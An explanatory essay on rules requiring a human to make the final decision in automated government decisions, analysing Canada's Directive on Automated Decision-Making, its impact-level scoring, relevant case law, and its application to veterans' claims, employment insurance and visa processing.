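# Rules that a human must make the final decision: impact levels in government automation and what they mean for clinical AI

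## What it means for a human to make the final decision

Governments, hospitals and insurers use software to help decide who gets a pension, a visa or a course of treatment. A final-decision rule requires a person, not the software, to make the last and binding decision in a case. Some of these rules apply only where a wrong decision could do serious harm. For example, Canadian federal departments answer a questionnaire about each system under the Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*. The score places the system at one of four impact levels, and a person must make the final decision for systems at the top two.

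Making the final decision can involve very different kinds of work. A radiologist who studies an image for ten minutes before glancing at the software's output makes the final decision, but a clerk who clicks "approve" four hundred times a day formally does too. Whether the clerk's approval should satisfy a rule requiring a human decision depends on the rule's purpose, and defenders of such rules have proposed at least four.

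### Where a person can act

For example, an applicant for disability benefits sends an agency a form, medical records and a work history. Software compares the file with criteria that staff wrote or that the software derived from past claims, and produces an output such as a score, a summary or a proposed refusal. An officer looks at the output and refuses the claim. The agency sends a letter, and the applicant can ask for reconsideration and then appeal.

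A person can act at several points along that path. Before the software produces any output, an officer can telephone the applicant's doctor for a missing report. Between the output and the decision, the officer can read the file and override the software, which means rejecting or changing its output in that case. After the refusal, an appeal tribunal can reverse it.

A scan follows a similar path. A technician takes a chest X-ray, software marks a patch on the lung as suspicious or marks nothing, a radiologist examines the image and writes a report, and the treating doctor acts on the report. The technician can retake a blurred image, and the radiologist can disagree with the mark. Errors are much harder to correct afterwards than in the benefits case, where a refused applicant has a letter and knows what to contest. A patient whose tumour the software missed has nothing to appeal, and may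 learn of the error only when the disease has advanced.

Every automated system involves people. The legal scholar Huq (2020) points out in *A Right to a Human Decision* that engineers choose the type of model, select and label the data, and tune the result. If any human contribution counted as a human decision, every system would meet the requirement. Huq therefore argues that a right to a human decision makes sense only as a right to human judgment at a particular moment, after the software has classified the person.

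An automated decision process can involve a person in three ways, which differ in what happens if the person does nothing. With a human in the loop, the process cannot finish until a person acts, so if the responsible officer is ill, no refusal goes out. With a human who monitors and can step in, the output takes effect unless that person intervenes, so refusals go out even if nobody is looking. With no human, the output takes effect and nobody has the job of examining the case, although an appeal may still be possible. In medicine, the first arrangement is called clinical decision support, which informs a clinician who makes the decision. The last is called autonomous clinical AI, whose output takes effect for a patient without a clinician reviewing that case.

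### Recommendation and decision

Canadian officials define an administrative decision as one made by an authorized official that affects someone's legal rights, privileges or interests. A recommendation has no legal effect until someone adopts it. The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* calls a decision fully automated when the system makes it alone. Partial automation includes a system that decides while an officer reviews the result, a system that settles an intermediate question before an officer decides, and a system that only gives the officer a score, summary or recommendation. The federal directive covers all of these, although reviewing a decision that already stands is a different job from making one.

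The label a department gives an output can also mislead. One of the guide's examples is a résumé-screening tool that passes the top candidates on to interview. The hiring manager makes the final decision only about the candidates who reach the interview, so the screening is the final decision for everyone else.

The Supreme Court of Canada faced a version of this problem, long before software was involved, in *Baker v. Canada (Minister of Citizenship and Immigration)* (1999). Mavis Baker, a Jamaican citizen, entered Canada as a visitor in 1981 and stayed, working illegally as a live-in domestic worker. In 1993 she asked to remain on humanitarian grounds. By then she had four Canadian children and a history of serious psychiatric illness. A junior immigration officer summarized her file and made a recommendation, and a senior officer considered the material and signed the refusal. In the notes,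 the junior officer cited her illness, her occupation and the number of her children and predicted that she would burden the welfare system for life, although her psychiatrist had written that with treatment she could become a productive member of society again.

The government argued that the senior officer had made the decision and had simply reviewed a subordinate's recommendation. The Court rejected this argument. It held that anyone who plays a significant part in a decision must be impartial, and that the notes, which also served as the reasons for the refusal, tainted the decision. If a program took the junior officer's place, a lawyer could at least argue that a flaw in its recommendation passes into the decision, whoever signs it. For that argument to succeed, a later court would have to extend the ruling from a prejudiced officer to a badly built model, a case the judges did not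 have in mind.

A person who makes the final decision with advice from software may show automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's output even when other evidence shows it is wrong. This includes acting on a false alarm and overlooking a problem because the machine raised no alarm.

### Procedural fairness

*Baker* is better known for its account of procedural fairness, the duty of officials to let people put their case and to decide it impartially. The Supreme Court of Canada listed five considerations that affect how much this duty requires: how closely the decision resembles a court's, what the statute provides (including whether there is an appeal), how much the decision matters to the person, what that person could legitimately expect, and which procedures the agency itself has chosen. Protections become stricter as the decision's effect on the person's life grows.

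Baker was entitled to full and fair consideration of her evidence and to written reasons. The judges did not require an interview, because she had been able to set out her situation in writing through her lawyer. High stakes therefore strengthen a person's claim to a careful process but don't determine what that process must include. Impact levels follow a similar logic, except that a department scores a whole system before anyone has applied, while a court weighs the stakes for the individual in front of it.

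### Four reasons for the rule

Legislatures give powers to particular officials. If a statute lets a minister waive a penalty, a program has no authority to waive it or refuse to, and an official who leaves the matter to the program has not made a decision. The legal maxim is *delegatus non potest delegare*, a delegate cannot delegate. In an April ruling, the Quebec Superior Court (2026) relied on it in a dispute over payments for residential care. The parties had picked an arbitrator from a list of ten, and the judge thought they could obviously expect that arbitrator to decide. Every authority supporting the arbitrator's own legal reasoning was fictitious or miscited, which is the usual sign of text from a language model. In translated extracts published by Sookman (2026), the judge concludes that the arbitrator abdicated his role, annuls the award and orders the parties to choose someone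 else. Researchers, clerks and translators may help, but the decision-maker must remain responsible for writing the decision.

Administrative Law Matters' *You Couldn't Make it Up* notes that this was a private arbitration, not a decision under a statute, but recommends the case as a warning to public tribunals. The judge also had to infer the delegation from the invented citations, and might not have detected it if the software had cited real cases.

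The principle also has limits. *Delegatus Non Potest Delegare*, a note by the law firm Torkin Manes, describes it as a presumption that covers discretionary and adjudicative decisions but not tasks that need no significant judgment. The note adds that a statute can displace the presumption expressly or by implication. By law, the decision on Baker's application belonged to the minister, but immigration officers made it in the minister's name. Butler's *Algorithmic Decision-Making, Delegation and the Modern Machinery of Government* finds that in Britain, a doctrine meant to keep discretion with the responsible official now permits a great deal of delegation. A legislature could presumably authorize a machine to decide, which would remove this reason for requiring a human.

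An official can also keep a power but fail to use it by following a policy set in advance instead of considering the case, which lawyers call fettering discretion. In the Federal Court of Appeal's *Stemijon Investments Ltd. v. Canada (Attorney General)* (2011), six companies had asked for relief from penalties and interest after filing tax forms late. According to Law Times' *No practical end served by setting aside Minister’s decision*, the minister had considered only three scenarios from a departmental circular and had not drawn on the statute that gave the power. The judges found that unreasonable, but they let the refusal stand because the companies' excuses had no merit. An official who approves each score as it arrives is in much the same position as that minister, with the program's criteria in place of the circular. *Discretion in the Automated Administrative State* (2023) argues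 that automated systems can fetter discretion that the legislature and the public expect someone to exercise. On the strongest version of the argument from legal power, the official must be willing to depart from the output, but in most files an outsider can see only the signature.

**Answerability.** When a decision ruins someone, a person should have to explain it, defend it in court and bear the consequences if it was careless. Casale (2022) warns that important public decisions now have no identifiable human who is accountable for them, and that judges cannot trace how a decision was made because machine-learning models are opaque. Huq doubts that humans and models differ so sharply, since human reasoning is also opaque, but accepts that people can often give their reasons when asked later.

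Under this argument, a named person must know enough to explain the decision, but that person does not obviously have to handle each case. A minister or hospital director who approved the system could answer for all its results. Naming a reviewer who had neither the time nor the authority to disagree gives an agency someone to blame but does not make anyone accountable.

**Errors and unusual cases.** Software works only from its inputs, which leave out some people's circumstances. Huq retells the story of Catherine Taylor, an Arkansas woman who lost federal housing assistance because an automated background check had flagged her by mistake. Nobody found the error until one conscientious official looked into it. A model's designers may also leave out a fact that matters for a few people but rarely for the rest. Having to write reasons can also help. The Quebec Superior Court quotes an appeal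 court's remark that decision-makers often discover a first impression was wrong when they try to justify it.

Human review serves this purpose only if the reviewer knows the subject, has time to read the file, has access to information that the software lacked and has the authority to override it. A signature alone is not enough. Even when these conditions are met, the argument depends on reviewers correcting more errors than they introduce, which has to be checked. Huq thinks they often do not, and cites, among other evidence, probation officers whose overrides made risk predictions less accurate. He is also unpersuaded by a narrower scheme in which only people whom the software has refused by a small margin may appeal to a human. Some of those who appeal will have been refused correctly, and a reviewer may approve them while still missing some people who, like Catherine Taylor, were refused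 wrongly. This is a serious objection to assuming that review helps, but it cannot show that review fails in a given clinic or benefits office, where the result will depend on who the reviewers are and what information they have.

One view is that people facing the loss of their home or liberty are owed a hearing by another person who can understand what that loss means, even if a machine would reach the same result. Solove and Matsumi (2023) argue in *AI, Algorithms, and Awful Humans* that decisions about people involve special emotional and moral considerations, and that the usual case for automation, which starts from human flaws, leaves these out.

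Huq tests the claim most thoroughly and rejects it. American law seldom protects personal participation for its own sake. Even the right to counsel in a criminal trial mostly means choosing somebody else to speak. A human decision is not always more dignified, either. Having a powerful stranger discuss and rank one's failings, perhaps in a few hurried minutes, can be more humiliating than an impersonal calculation. An applicant who wants an explanation may get a clearer one from another program, and one who hopes for mercy has, by definition, no right to it. Huq would replace the right to a human decision with a right to a "well-calibrated machine decision".

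These are good arguments against anyone who values a hearing for its effects. They are weaker against someone who holds that the state's moral claim on a citizen's obedience depends on letting that citizen take part in person. Huq admits in a footnote that he has no complete answer to that position, and says only that he does not find it compelling. Other critics share his doubts about the right but draw a different conclusion. Adam-Prassl (2026), in *The Right to a Human Decision*, concludes that it has failed to achieve any of its aims, including accuracy and dignity, and wants legal mechanisms that foster human agency, which a human in the loop cannot secure alone. Kaminski and Urban (2021), in *The Right to Contest AI*, propose an individual right to challenge a decision, modelled on due process. If people are owed a hearing, an appeal before a person who listens might provide it better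 than an official who signs the original refusal without meeting them.

Nevada's plan for unemployment-benefit rulings could meet some of the four demands without meeting the others. AUSPUBLAW's *Reason Giving Without Reasoners* (2025) describes a tool that would read the hearing transcript and the evidence, then recommend that the state approve, deny or modify a claim. A human referee would review each recommendation and sign it if they agreed. If they disagreed, they would revise the document and the agency would investigate the discrepancy. The state hoped to cut the time for a ruling from three hours to five minutes. A named, authorized official would issue every ruling. But five minutes is very little time to find a mistake in a transcript, and disagreeing makes more work than agreeing. If the referee who signs did not conduct the hearing, the claimant cannot tell whether anyone with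 the power to decide took in what she said.

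## Canada's directive: how a score becomes a duty to have a human decide

The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* gives all the federal departments it covers one procedure for determining which systems need a human decision-maker, whereas Nevada planned its five-minute reviews for a single program. The directive sets out what departments must do at each of the four impact levels.

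The Treasury Board is a committee of cabinet ministers that sets management rules for the public service. Its directive is an order from the government to its own departments, not a statute, which affects who has to follow it and what happens if they don't.

### Who has to follow it

The directive applies to departments listed in three schedules of the Financial Administration Act, about 97 institutions by the Government of Canada's count. *SCITUS* (2026), a proposal for adapting American guidance on AI risk to Canada, gives about 400, but the lower number comes from the officials who run the directive.

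The largest gap in the directive's coverage is probably the Canada Revenue Agency, which collects taxes and pays out benefits. Its governing statute exempts it, and another statute exempts the Invest in Canada Hub, which tries to attract foreign investors. The Canadian Armed Forces are also outside the directive because they are not a department under the Act. The Department of National Defence is one, so the same hiring tool could be covered when the department uses it but not when the Armed Forces do.

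A separate policy exempts national security systems from the directive. Officials still ask departments to comply with as many of its requirements as they can without endangering security. For example, a department could withhold sensitive details from the public but still test the system for bias as usual.

It has become less clear whether the directive applies to the agents of Parliament, who report to Parliament and not to a minister. The 2023 version exempted seven of them by name, including the Auditor General and the Privacy Commissioner, and the Government of Canada (2024) repeated the exemption in its first guide to the directive's scope. Officials then deleted the list from the draft of the next amendments, and the June 2025 edition of the guide no longer mentions these offices. Under the draft, the directive applies to them only if the government's wider policy on services and technology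 does.

Provinces, cities and private companies are outside the directive, and so are the hospitals that provinces run or fund.

### Which systems count

The directive applies to a system that meets five conditions. A covered department uses the system, and built, bought or significantly modified it after 1 April 2020. The system plays some part in an administrative decision, replaces or assists a person's judgment, and is in production, meaning its output affects real people. A small pilot counts as production if it contributes to decisions on actual files, but a trial on sample data does not.

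Because partial automation counts, a department can't avoid the requirements by having an officer sign each result. The Government of Canada's examples include software that estimates the probability of fraud in a transaction, software that summarizes a file for the officer who decides eligibility, and software that sorts applications by complexity using machine-generated criteria. None of these programs rejects an applicant by itself, but each can change how an officer sees the applicant.

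The condition about judgment excludes some systems that refuse people on their own. If a regulation limits a program to people aged 18 or over, software that applies the limit is outside the directive, because applying it takes no judgment. A human reviewer would have no discretion to waive the limit, but could notice that the birth date on file was wrong. Catherine Taylor lost her housing assistance through a similar factual mistake, and strict legal rules don't prevent such mistakes.

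A system may need to be assessed again after it changes. A department that uses an existing tool on a new group of clients, or gives it new analytical abilities, must treat it as a new system. Security patches do not trigger this requirement, nor does routine retraining that does not significantly change how the model functions. Departments decide for themselves what "significantly" means.

### How the text has changed

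Officials began drafting the directive in October 2017 and launched it in March 2019, according to the Government of Canada's *Progress on AI in government*. New systems had to comply from April 2020. The Treasury Board has amended the text three times since, in April 2021, April 2023 and June 2025. The Government of Canada (2021) version called for a review every six months, but the 2023 version calls for one only every two years.

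The 2023 amendments followed an internal review. The Government of Canada's *Report on the third review of the Directive on Automated Decision Making* found that departments had to get outside experts to review some systems, but did not have to complete those reviews by a particular date or publish anything about them. It also found the deadline for releasing the impact assessment unclear, so a department could start using a system before publishing its assessment. The amendments closed this gap by requiring publication before launch. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) notes that they also extended the directive to the government's internal services, and so to systems that affect federal employees.

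For the directive's fourth review, officials circulated a draft, the Government of Canada's *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024), and took comments until 8 January 2025. The amended directive took effect on 24 June 2025. The government said the changes increased transparency, made senior officials more accountable, and improved testing and monitoring. Departments had until 24 June 2026 to bring systems developed or bought before 24 June 2025 into compliance, according to The Button Newsletter's *Responsible AI in the Canadian Public Sector*.

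The Treasury Board changed the draft before adopting it. The duty to consult lawyers was subsection 6.3.10 in the draft, but the Government of Canada's current guidance on the questionnaire, updated in May 2026, cites it as 6.3.12, so officials must have added or split some provisions.

### What each level requires

In the 2023 version, the rule for Levels III and IV is "The final decision must be made by a human." The draft for the 2025 amendments repeats this sentence word for word. The table gives the main requirements at each level as they stood in that draft.

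| | Level I | Level II | Level III | Level IV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human involvement | The system may decide alone; people check its quality and can override it | Same as Level I | A person reviews the output and makes the final decision | Same as Level III |
| Peer review | None | At least one expert | At least one expert | At least two experts |
| Explanation | A published account of how the system works | Also an individual explanation with any refusal | Same as Level II | Same as Level II |
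| Training | Basic training for each role | Same as Level I | Recurring training that includes technical aspects | Same as Level III |
| Approval | Assistant deputy minister | Assistant deputy minister | Deputy head | Treasury Board |

An assistant deputy minister is the senior official in charge of a program, and a deputy head is the public servant who runs the whole department. A Level IV system needs approval from ministers. Under the 2023 version, no specific person had to approve a system at Level I or II. The draft requires a senior official to approve every system, which partly meets the demand that a named person be answerable.

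When the department refuses an applicant, the individual explanation has to cover the main factors behind the software's output and how officers used that output. An officer who accepted a score without question would still have to explain how they used it. At Level I, an applicant gets only the general account.

The 2023 version requires "specific human intervention points" during the process and a human final decision. The draft adds that people review the system's decisions or recommendations for accuracy and appropriateness, and can override them. Reviewing for appropriateness is useful because an officer has to think about the applicant to judge whether refusal is appropriate. An officer who checks only whether the software applied its criteria correctly is fettering discretion, as the minister did in *Stemijon*.

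Neither version of the directive sets a minimum time for the review, requires that the officer see evidence the software lacked, or limits how many files an officer may handle in a day. A department could meet the requirement that a human make the final decision with reviews as short as Nevada's. Training might help, and the draft extends it to Level I, but it also drops the older requirement that departments using Level IV systems have a way to verify that staff completed it.

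### How the score works

The Government of Canada's current questionnaire has 65 risk questions, worth up to 169 points, and 41 mitigation questions, worth up to 77. The risk questions produce the raw impact score and fall into six areas of very unequal weight.

| Area | Questions | Maximum points | Share of maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project | 10 | 22 | 13% |
| System | 9 | 17 | 10% |
| Algorithm | 9 | 15 | 9% |
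| Decision | 1 | 8 | 5% |
| Impact | 20 | 52 | 31% |
| Data | 16 | 55 | 33% |

The Government of Canada's *Text changes to the Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* (2025) gives the wording of the questions. In the impact area, a department states whether the effects of a decision are reversible and how long they could last. It rates the possible effects on people's rights, dignity, health and economic interests on a scale from little or no impact to very high impact, and explains each rating. It also states whether the system makes the decision or only contributes to it. The only scored question on the decision is about its type, such as social assistance, immigration or policing. Topics in the data questions include personal information, security classification, who controls the data, and whether the system analyses free text or images.

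The mitigation questions cover safeguards, such as whether the department consulted the people most affected, tested its data for bias, keeps a log of overrides and offers a way to challenge the decision. If the mitigation score is at least 80% of the maximum (61.6 points, so 62 in practice), the department deducts 15% from the raw impact score to get the current score. Otherwise, the current score equals the raw impact score. The department then divides the current score by 169. A result of up to 25% is Level I, 26% to 50% is Level II, 51% to 75% is Level III, and anything higher is Level IV.

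Some invented scores show how this works. They are arithmetic illustrations and do not describe real systems.

Suppose a system has a raw impact score of 95 out of 169, or 56%. That puts it at Level III, where a person must make the final decision. If the department has earned 62 mitigation points, the score is reduced by 15% to 80.75, or 48%. That puts the system at Level II, where the software may decide alone. With 61 mitigation points the department would get no deduction, so a single point for something like record-keeping can determine whether an applicant is entitled to a human decision.

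The deduction has the same effect on every raw score from 87 to 99. A raw score of 102 or more stays at Level III or above whatever safeguards the department has. The deduction can also lower a system from Level IV to Level III. For example, a raw score of 140 (83%) falls to 119 (70%). A human must still make the final decision, but the department no longer needs a second expert reviewer or approval from the Treasury Board.

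Next, suppose a department gives the worst possible answers in the two areas that come closest to measuring harm, impact (52 points) and type of decision (8 points), and the system scores nothing elsewhere. The total is 60 out of 169, or 36%, which puts the system at Level II, where a human doesn't have to make the final decision. To be clearly within Level III, the system would need another 27 points from the project, system, algorithm and data areas.

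Conversely, a system could be subject to the final-decision rule without the department reporting any serious effect on anyone. A system with no points for impact or type of decision and the maximum for everything else scores 109. That is 64%, or 55% after the deduction, and both are Level III.

Neither of these extremes is likely. A system that can irreversibly damage people's lives will usually hold personal information about them and attract public scrutiny, and it will get points for both. But the examples show that the level measures how risky the whole project is, and that the harm a wrong decision could do accounts for only about a third of that measure.

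### Whether anyone can set the level aside

The Government of Canada's guidance has no procedure for directly raising a level that an official thinks is plainly too low. A department can change a system's level only by completing a new assessment with updated information. No single answer triggers Level III or IV, so a department can rate a decision's effects as irreversible and very high and still arrive at Level II.

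This created an open conflict in the 2023 version of the directive, which describes Level IV decisions as having very high impacts that are often irreversible and perpetual. The system with full marks for impact fits that description, yet its score puts it at Level II. The score takes precedence, because departments must apply the requirements that the assessment determines. The November 2024 draft removes some of the conflict by rewriting the descriptions to refer to the system's context and data as well as the decision's effects. The scoring is unchanged, and a reader who assumes that "very high impact" refers to what may happen to the applicant will still be misled.

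A department can ask a government-wide board that reviews technology projects for an exception to a particular requirement, once an assistant deputy minister and the department's chief information officer have approved the request. An exception removes the requirement but doesn't change the system's impact level. In principle, a department could request an exception to the rule that a human must make the final decision.

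A fixed formula has an advantage, because if officials could adjust levels case by case, most of the pressure would come from program managers who want a lower level. A rule that let the responsible official raise a level but never lower it would avoid that problem. A department can do this informally by keeping an officer in charge of decisions at Level II, but the directive does not require it.

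### Departments score themselves

The department that wants the system also fills in the questionnaire. It may want the system to reduce a backlog or lower the cost of a program, both of which the form lists as possible reasons, and requiring an officer to decide each case makes both goals harder to achieve. The previous version of the online tool, the Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment*, takes at least 35 minutes to complete. It stores no answers, and departments can use it as many times as they need.

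A team may have an honest reason to repeat the assessment, such as checking at the design stage whether leaving out a planned data source would lower the score. But it could also try more generous answers until the impact level dropped. The government keeps no record of earlier attempts, so anyone looking at the final result would have trouble telling which had happened.

Departments complete the assessment at the start of the design phase and again before launch. The main protection is that they publish the second result. The Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* for one system shows the level, both scores and the points for each answer, so an outsider can recalculate the scores. The department also has to explain its choice of an answer such as "moderate impact" and be ready to produce documents on request, but an outsider can't check the evidence behind the answer.

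Peer review is more thorough, and the November 2024 draft strengthens it by having experts review the impact assessment as well as the system. Previously, an expert could examine a model closely without considering whether the department had scored it correctly. The draft also removes the option to publish the system's specifications in an academic journal instead of consulting an expert. Under the Government of Canada's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems*, reviewers need relevant experience and a security clearance. They may be academics, but also public servants from another institution or contractors paid by the department.

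Peer review starts only at Level II, though. If a department wrongly scores a system at Level I, the system doesn't require the expert review that might have caught the mistake. A system that belongs at Level III but scores at Level II gets a reviewer, who could object. This case is probably more important for the final-decision rule, and the draft handles it reasonably well if the reviewer is willing to tell a client that its score is too low.

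### Unknown answers

Under the current guidance, a department that does not know the answer to a question should choose the option with the lowest score. This is strict for mitigation questions, because a department that can't say whether a safeguard exists gets little or no credit for it. But it is lenient for risk questions, because an unknown risk is scored as absent, or as close to absent as the options allow.

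In another invented example, a system has a raw impact score of 88, or 52%, which puts it at Level III. If the department did not know the answers to questions that added four of those points, the score would be 84, just under 50%, and the system would be at Level II. The department would therefore have to provide a human decision-maker only if it had investigated its system thoroughly enough to answer those questions.

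The 2025 questionnaire softens this in a few places. A department can answer that it is unsure whether its training and testing data represent the people it serves, or whether biases in the data could lead to discrimination. It must then explain why, so readers can at least see the doubt. Whether the doubt also raises the score depends on how many points the tool gives to "unsure". Most of the other risk questions have no such option. Giving unknown answers the highest score until the department has found out would be safer, and would give departments a reason to investigate.

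### Data and safeguards in the score

Data has the most points of any area, with 55 against 52 for impact. It is reasonable to give data weight, because unrepresentative or outdated records cause wrong decisions and a leak of personal information is itself a harm. But a few of the questions, such as whether the system connects to other IT systems and what security classification its input has, have little to do with whether a person should decide. A secret database needs strong security, but that is not an obvious reason to have an officer make the final decision on each file.

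The 15% deduction has a similar problem. According to the Government of Canada's guidance, carrying out the directive's required safeguards does not change a project's level. Yet many of the safeguards that earn mitigation points, such as a process for challenging decisions, are ones the directive already requires, so a department can earn much of the credit by complying. It could even ignore consultation, worth 10 points, and still qualify for the deduction, because it needs only 62 points and the remaining mitigation questions are worth 67.

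The deduction encourages departments to build safeguards early, and it does limited damage because it affects only systems fairly close to a boundary. Whether it makes sense to trade a human decision for safeguards depends on what the human decision is for. Well-tested data and a good appeal process might catch some of the errors a human would, but data testing can't give people a hearing before another person or keep a power with the official who legally holds it. Some of the trades are odd whatever the purpose. Logging overrides and training staff about automation bias are most useful where an officer reviews each case, yet both earn points, and a department can earn enough from such measures that it no longer needs the officer.

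The weights are not settled. *How Canada's Algorithmic Impact Assessment Process and Algorithm Has Evolved* (Kaye, 2024) describes repeated changes to the criteria and scoring by a team that regards the tool as a work in progress. An earlier edition of the Government of Canada's guidance lists 51 risk questions and 34 mitigation questions, compared with 65 and 41 now. Revision is a good sign in a new tool, but it means that two systems with the same raw score may have been assessed on different questions, and that a department that reassesses an unchanged system may get a different impact level.

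### After the launch

An assessment done before launch can't show whether the officer assigned to review each output will still be reading the files a year later. AIGS Canada's *AIGS weighs in on the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2025) asks for continuous monitoring, stronger human oversight and mandatory safety cases, which are documented arguments that a system is safe enough for its intended use. The group models its proposal on nuclear power and aviation. That standard would be burdensome for a tool that sorts mail, but it is easier to defend for the Level IV systems that need ministers' approval.

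The November 2024 draft moves some way in this direction by requiring departments to document complaints, unexpected effects and every human override, and to use what they find to correct problems. This may be the draft's most valuable change for the final-decision rule, because it would produce evidence about what the officers are doing. If officers reject one recommendation in ten, they are doing more than signing. If they reject one in ten thousand, the software may be excellent or the officers may have stopped checking. To find out which, the department would need to have someone decide a sample of cases without seeing the software's output. The log also would not show which overrides were mistaken unless the department followed up those cases.

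The public may not see any of this. In *Bureaucratic Silences*, Das, Tessono and colleagues (2026) examined all 409 entries in the federal register of AI systems, which the government released in November 2025. They found that the entries describe the technology and its efficiency but mostly leave out the discretion of the staff who use it, their training and how they handle uncertainty. A citizen would therefore learn little from the register about whether officers defer to the software. The study can't answer that question either, because it covers the register's descriptions and not the systems at work, and many of the 409 systems play no part in administrative decisions. The draft would add an annual public summary of what departments report, which could help if it included override rates.

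### What happens if a department does not comply

Under the consequences section of the 2023 version, the Treasury Board may take any measure that it considers appropriate and that the Financial Administration Act allows. A separate framework sets out consequences for institutions and individual officials. There are no fixed penalties, and the ministers who would punish a department belong to the same government that wants its services to run quickly.

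The November 2024 draft deletes this section. The deletion may matter less than it seems to, because the framework is a separate document and the Treasury Board's powers come from the Act. Under the draft, Canada's chief information officer would instead monitor how departments apply the directive and would recommend improvements. Before launching a system, each department would also have to send the Secretariat a summary of how the system is fair and meets the requirements. That would give officials a chance to object before anyone is harmed, but they would again be relying on the department's own account.

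Neither the directive nor the draft gives applicants a way to challenge the impact level. The directive requires departments to tell people how to challenge a decision, and the draft adds that the options must be timely, effective and easy to use. The published assessment could still matter in court because, under *Baker*, courts give weight to an agency's own procedures and to a person's legitimate expectations. If an assessment puts a system at Level III and no officer decided the case, the applicant can argue that the government promised a human decision and did not provide one. At Level II, the government made no such promise, so the applicant would have to persuade a judge that fairness required a human decision anyway.

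## Veterans' claims and visa applications: the Canadian rule in use

Veterans Affairs Canada promises that an employee will make the final decision on every disability claim, including those that software has summarized. Depending on the claim, the employee may read only the summary or the entire medical file.

### A summary of a veteran's records

A disability claim can include a large volume of medical and service records. According to the Office of the Veterans Ombud's *Disability Benefit Adjudication Process*, staff first collect these records, then a decision-maker determines whether a chronic or permanent condition is related to the veteran's service, and the claim moves on to an assessment stage. The department's Claim Summary Tool uses AI to summarize key details from the file. The summary links to the original documents, according to the Government of Canada's record of the tool's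 impact assessment, published on 17 February 2026. So far the department uses the tool only for first applications for two benefits, the Disability Pension and Pain and Suffering Compensation.

According to Veterans Affairs Canada's *Claim Summary Tool*, if the tool's summary clearly supports a claim, an employee can approve it without reading every document. Otherwise, the employee must read the entire file before deciding. The tool doesn't recommend a result for the employee to override, but the employee can disregard the summary or check a detail against the original document.

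An employee who refuses a claim has therefore had a chance to see whatever the software left out. The summary may still affect how they read the file. If it shows no sign of a service injury, they may go through hundreds of pages without expecting to find one.

For a quick approval, the employee mainly decides whether the summary is good enough. Veterans Affairs Canada tells veterans that a trained decision-maker always reviews their file, but in these cases that can mean reviewing a summary of it. If the software has misread a doctor's note, the employee will probably notice only by opening the link. The department says staff carefully verify all important details, but it doesn't say whether they must open any originals before approving a claim.

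Most such mistakes would favour the veteran at public expense, but a claim could also be approved for too little. If staff also relied on the summary at the assessment stage, and it omitted a specialist's report that the condition had worsened, the veteran could receive less than the records support. The rule about reading the whole file would not help, because nobody had refused the claim. The veteran would have to notice the problem and ask for a review.

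The rule also affects which decision is easier. Under Nevada's plan for unemployment benefits, a referee who disagreed with the software had more work than one who signed. At Veterans Affairs, refusing takes more work than approving, so a tired employee will be tempted to approve. This is reasonable for a program whose main aim is to avoid turning away injured veterans.

The department tested the tool by comparing decisions made with and without it. It calls the test successful, but its account doesn't give the number of claims or how often the decisions matched. Veterans do learn from the decision letter that AI helped process their claim, and they can request a copy of the summary, which stays on the official file.

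Neither the department's explanation of the tool nor the portal's description of the assessment gives the impact level. A veteran who reads both cannot tell whether the department has chosen to have a human make the decision or the directive requires it. The department could end that practice on its own at Level II, but would need an exception at Level III.

The Open Government Portal also lists two assessments the department released earlier, one for its Mental Health Benefit in December 2022 and one for automation in disability-benefit decisions in January 2024. Their descriptions name the project and explain what an impact assessment is, but not what the software does or who decides. The 2026 description explains both, but none of the three gives a score or level.

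### Employment insurance at Level I

Employment insurance pays benefits to people who have lost their jobs. The government may have to recalculate a benefit when it receives new information, such as a corrected record from an employer. This has led to about 300,000 recalculations a year since 2013, and more than 1.7 million during the pandemic.

Employment and Social Development Canada trained a model to reduce this workload. The model, a random forest that combines the predictions of many decision trees, predicts whether recalculating an old claim would raise the benefit, lower it or leave it unchanged. The department closes files where the model predicts no change, so officers can concentrate on the others. In June 2026, the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Question Period Note* (2026) still listed these recalculations among the government's uses of AI.

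The Government of Canada's assessment of the system, released in April 2024, gives it a raw impact score of 30 and puts it at Level I. Questions about data account for 18 of those points. Officials answered that the stakes were not very high and that claimants were not particularly vulnerable, and they rated every type of effect as little or none. They classified the system as partial automation, but when a file is closed based on its prediction, an officer recalculates the benefit only if the file comes up in a random spot check or the claimant asks about it.

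Officials report that the model accurately identifies claims with no change 90% of the time, but they don't say exactly what that means. If this means that nine in ten of the closed files really needed no change, closing 100,000 files would leave about 10,000 benefits wrong, some too high and some too low. According to the assessment, the worst outcome is closing the file of someone who is owed more. That person can get a recalculation by asking for one, but may have no reason to ask because, like the patient whose tumour the software missed, they have no refusal to contest.

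The written explanations do little to support the low ratings. Officials repeated the same paragraph about reducing officers' workload to explain why the effects would be reversible and why the effects on rights and dignity would be small. An expert reviewer might have objected, but the rule doesn't require expert review for a Level I system.

The Government of Canada also published an assessment of a similar recalculation project, which had a lower raw score (27 points) but was rated higher, at Level II. This is probably because the two assessments used different versions of the questionnaire. If the boundary between Levels I and II was 25% of the maximum score in both versions, the maximum was below 108 for the project with 27 points and at least 120 for the one with 30. Claimants therefore had different safeguards under two systems that did nearly the same job. For example, a refusal involving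 the Level II system would require an individual explanation.

### Why software approves and officers refuse

An immigration decision usually involves two questions. Eligibility is whether the applicant meets the conditions of the program, such as being enrolled at a recognized school. Admissibility is whether a criminal record, a security risk or a similar problem bars the applicant from Canada.

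Immigration, Refugees and Citizenship Canada (IRCC) uses software to sort visitor-visa applications. IRCC's *Advanced Data Analytics to Sort and Help Process Temporary Resident Visa Applications* (2022) explains that the software identifies simple applications, such as those from some people who were approved to visit Canada in the past ten years. It sorts the rest by complexity and sends them to officers. For routine applications from overseas, the software approves eligibility, and an officer then checks admissibility and makes the final decision, according to IRCC's *Uses of technology across the department*. The Government of Canada has also published an assessment of a system that approves the eligibility of work-permit applicants already in Canada.

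*Canada's New Automation Tool To Fast-Track Study Permit Extensions* (Immigration News Canada, 2025) describes the assessment of a newer system for study permit extensions, which IRCC published on 12 November 2025. Every extension application from inside Canada goes through a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no tests whose path anyone can follow. The system can approve eligibility or pass the file to an officer, but it can't refuse an application or recommend a refusal.

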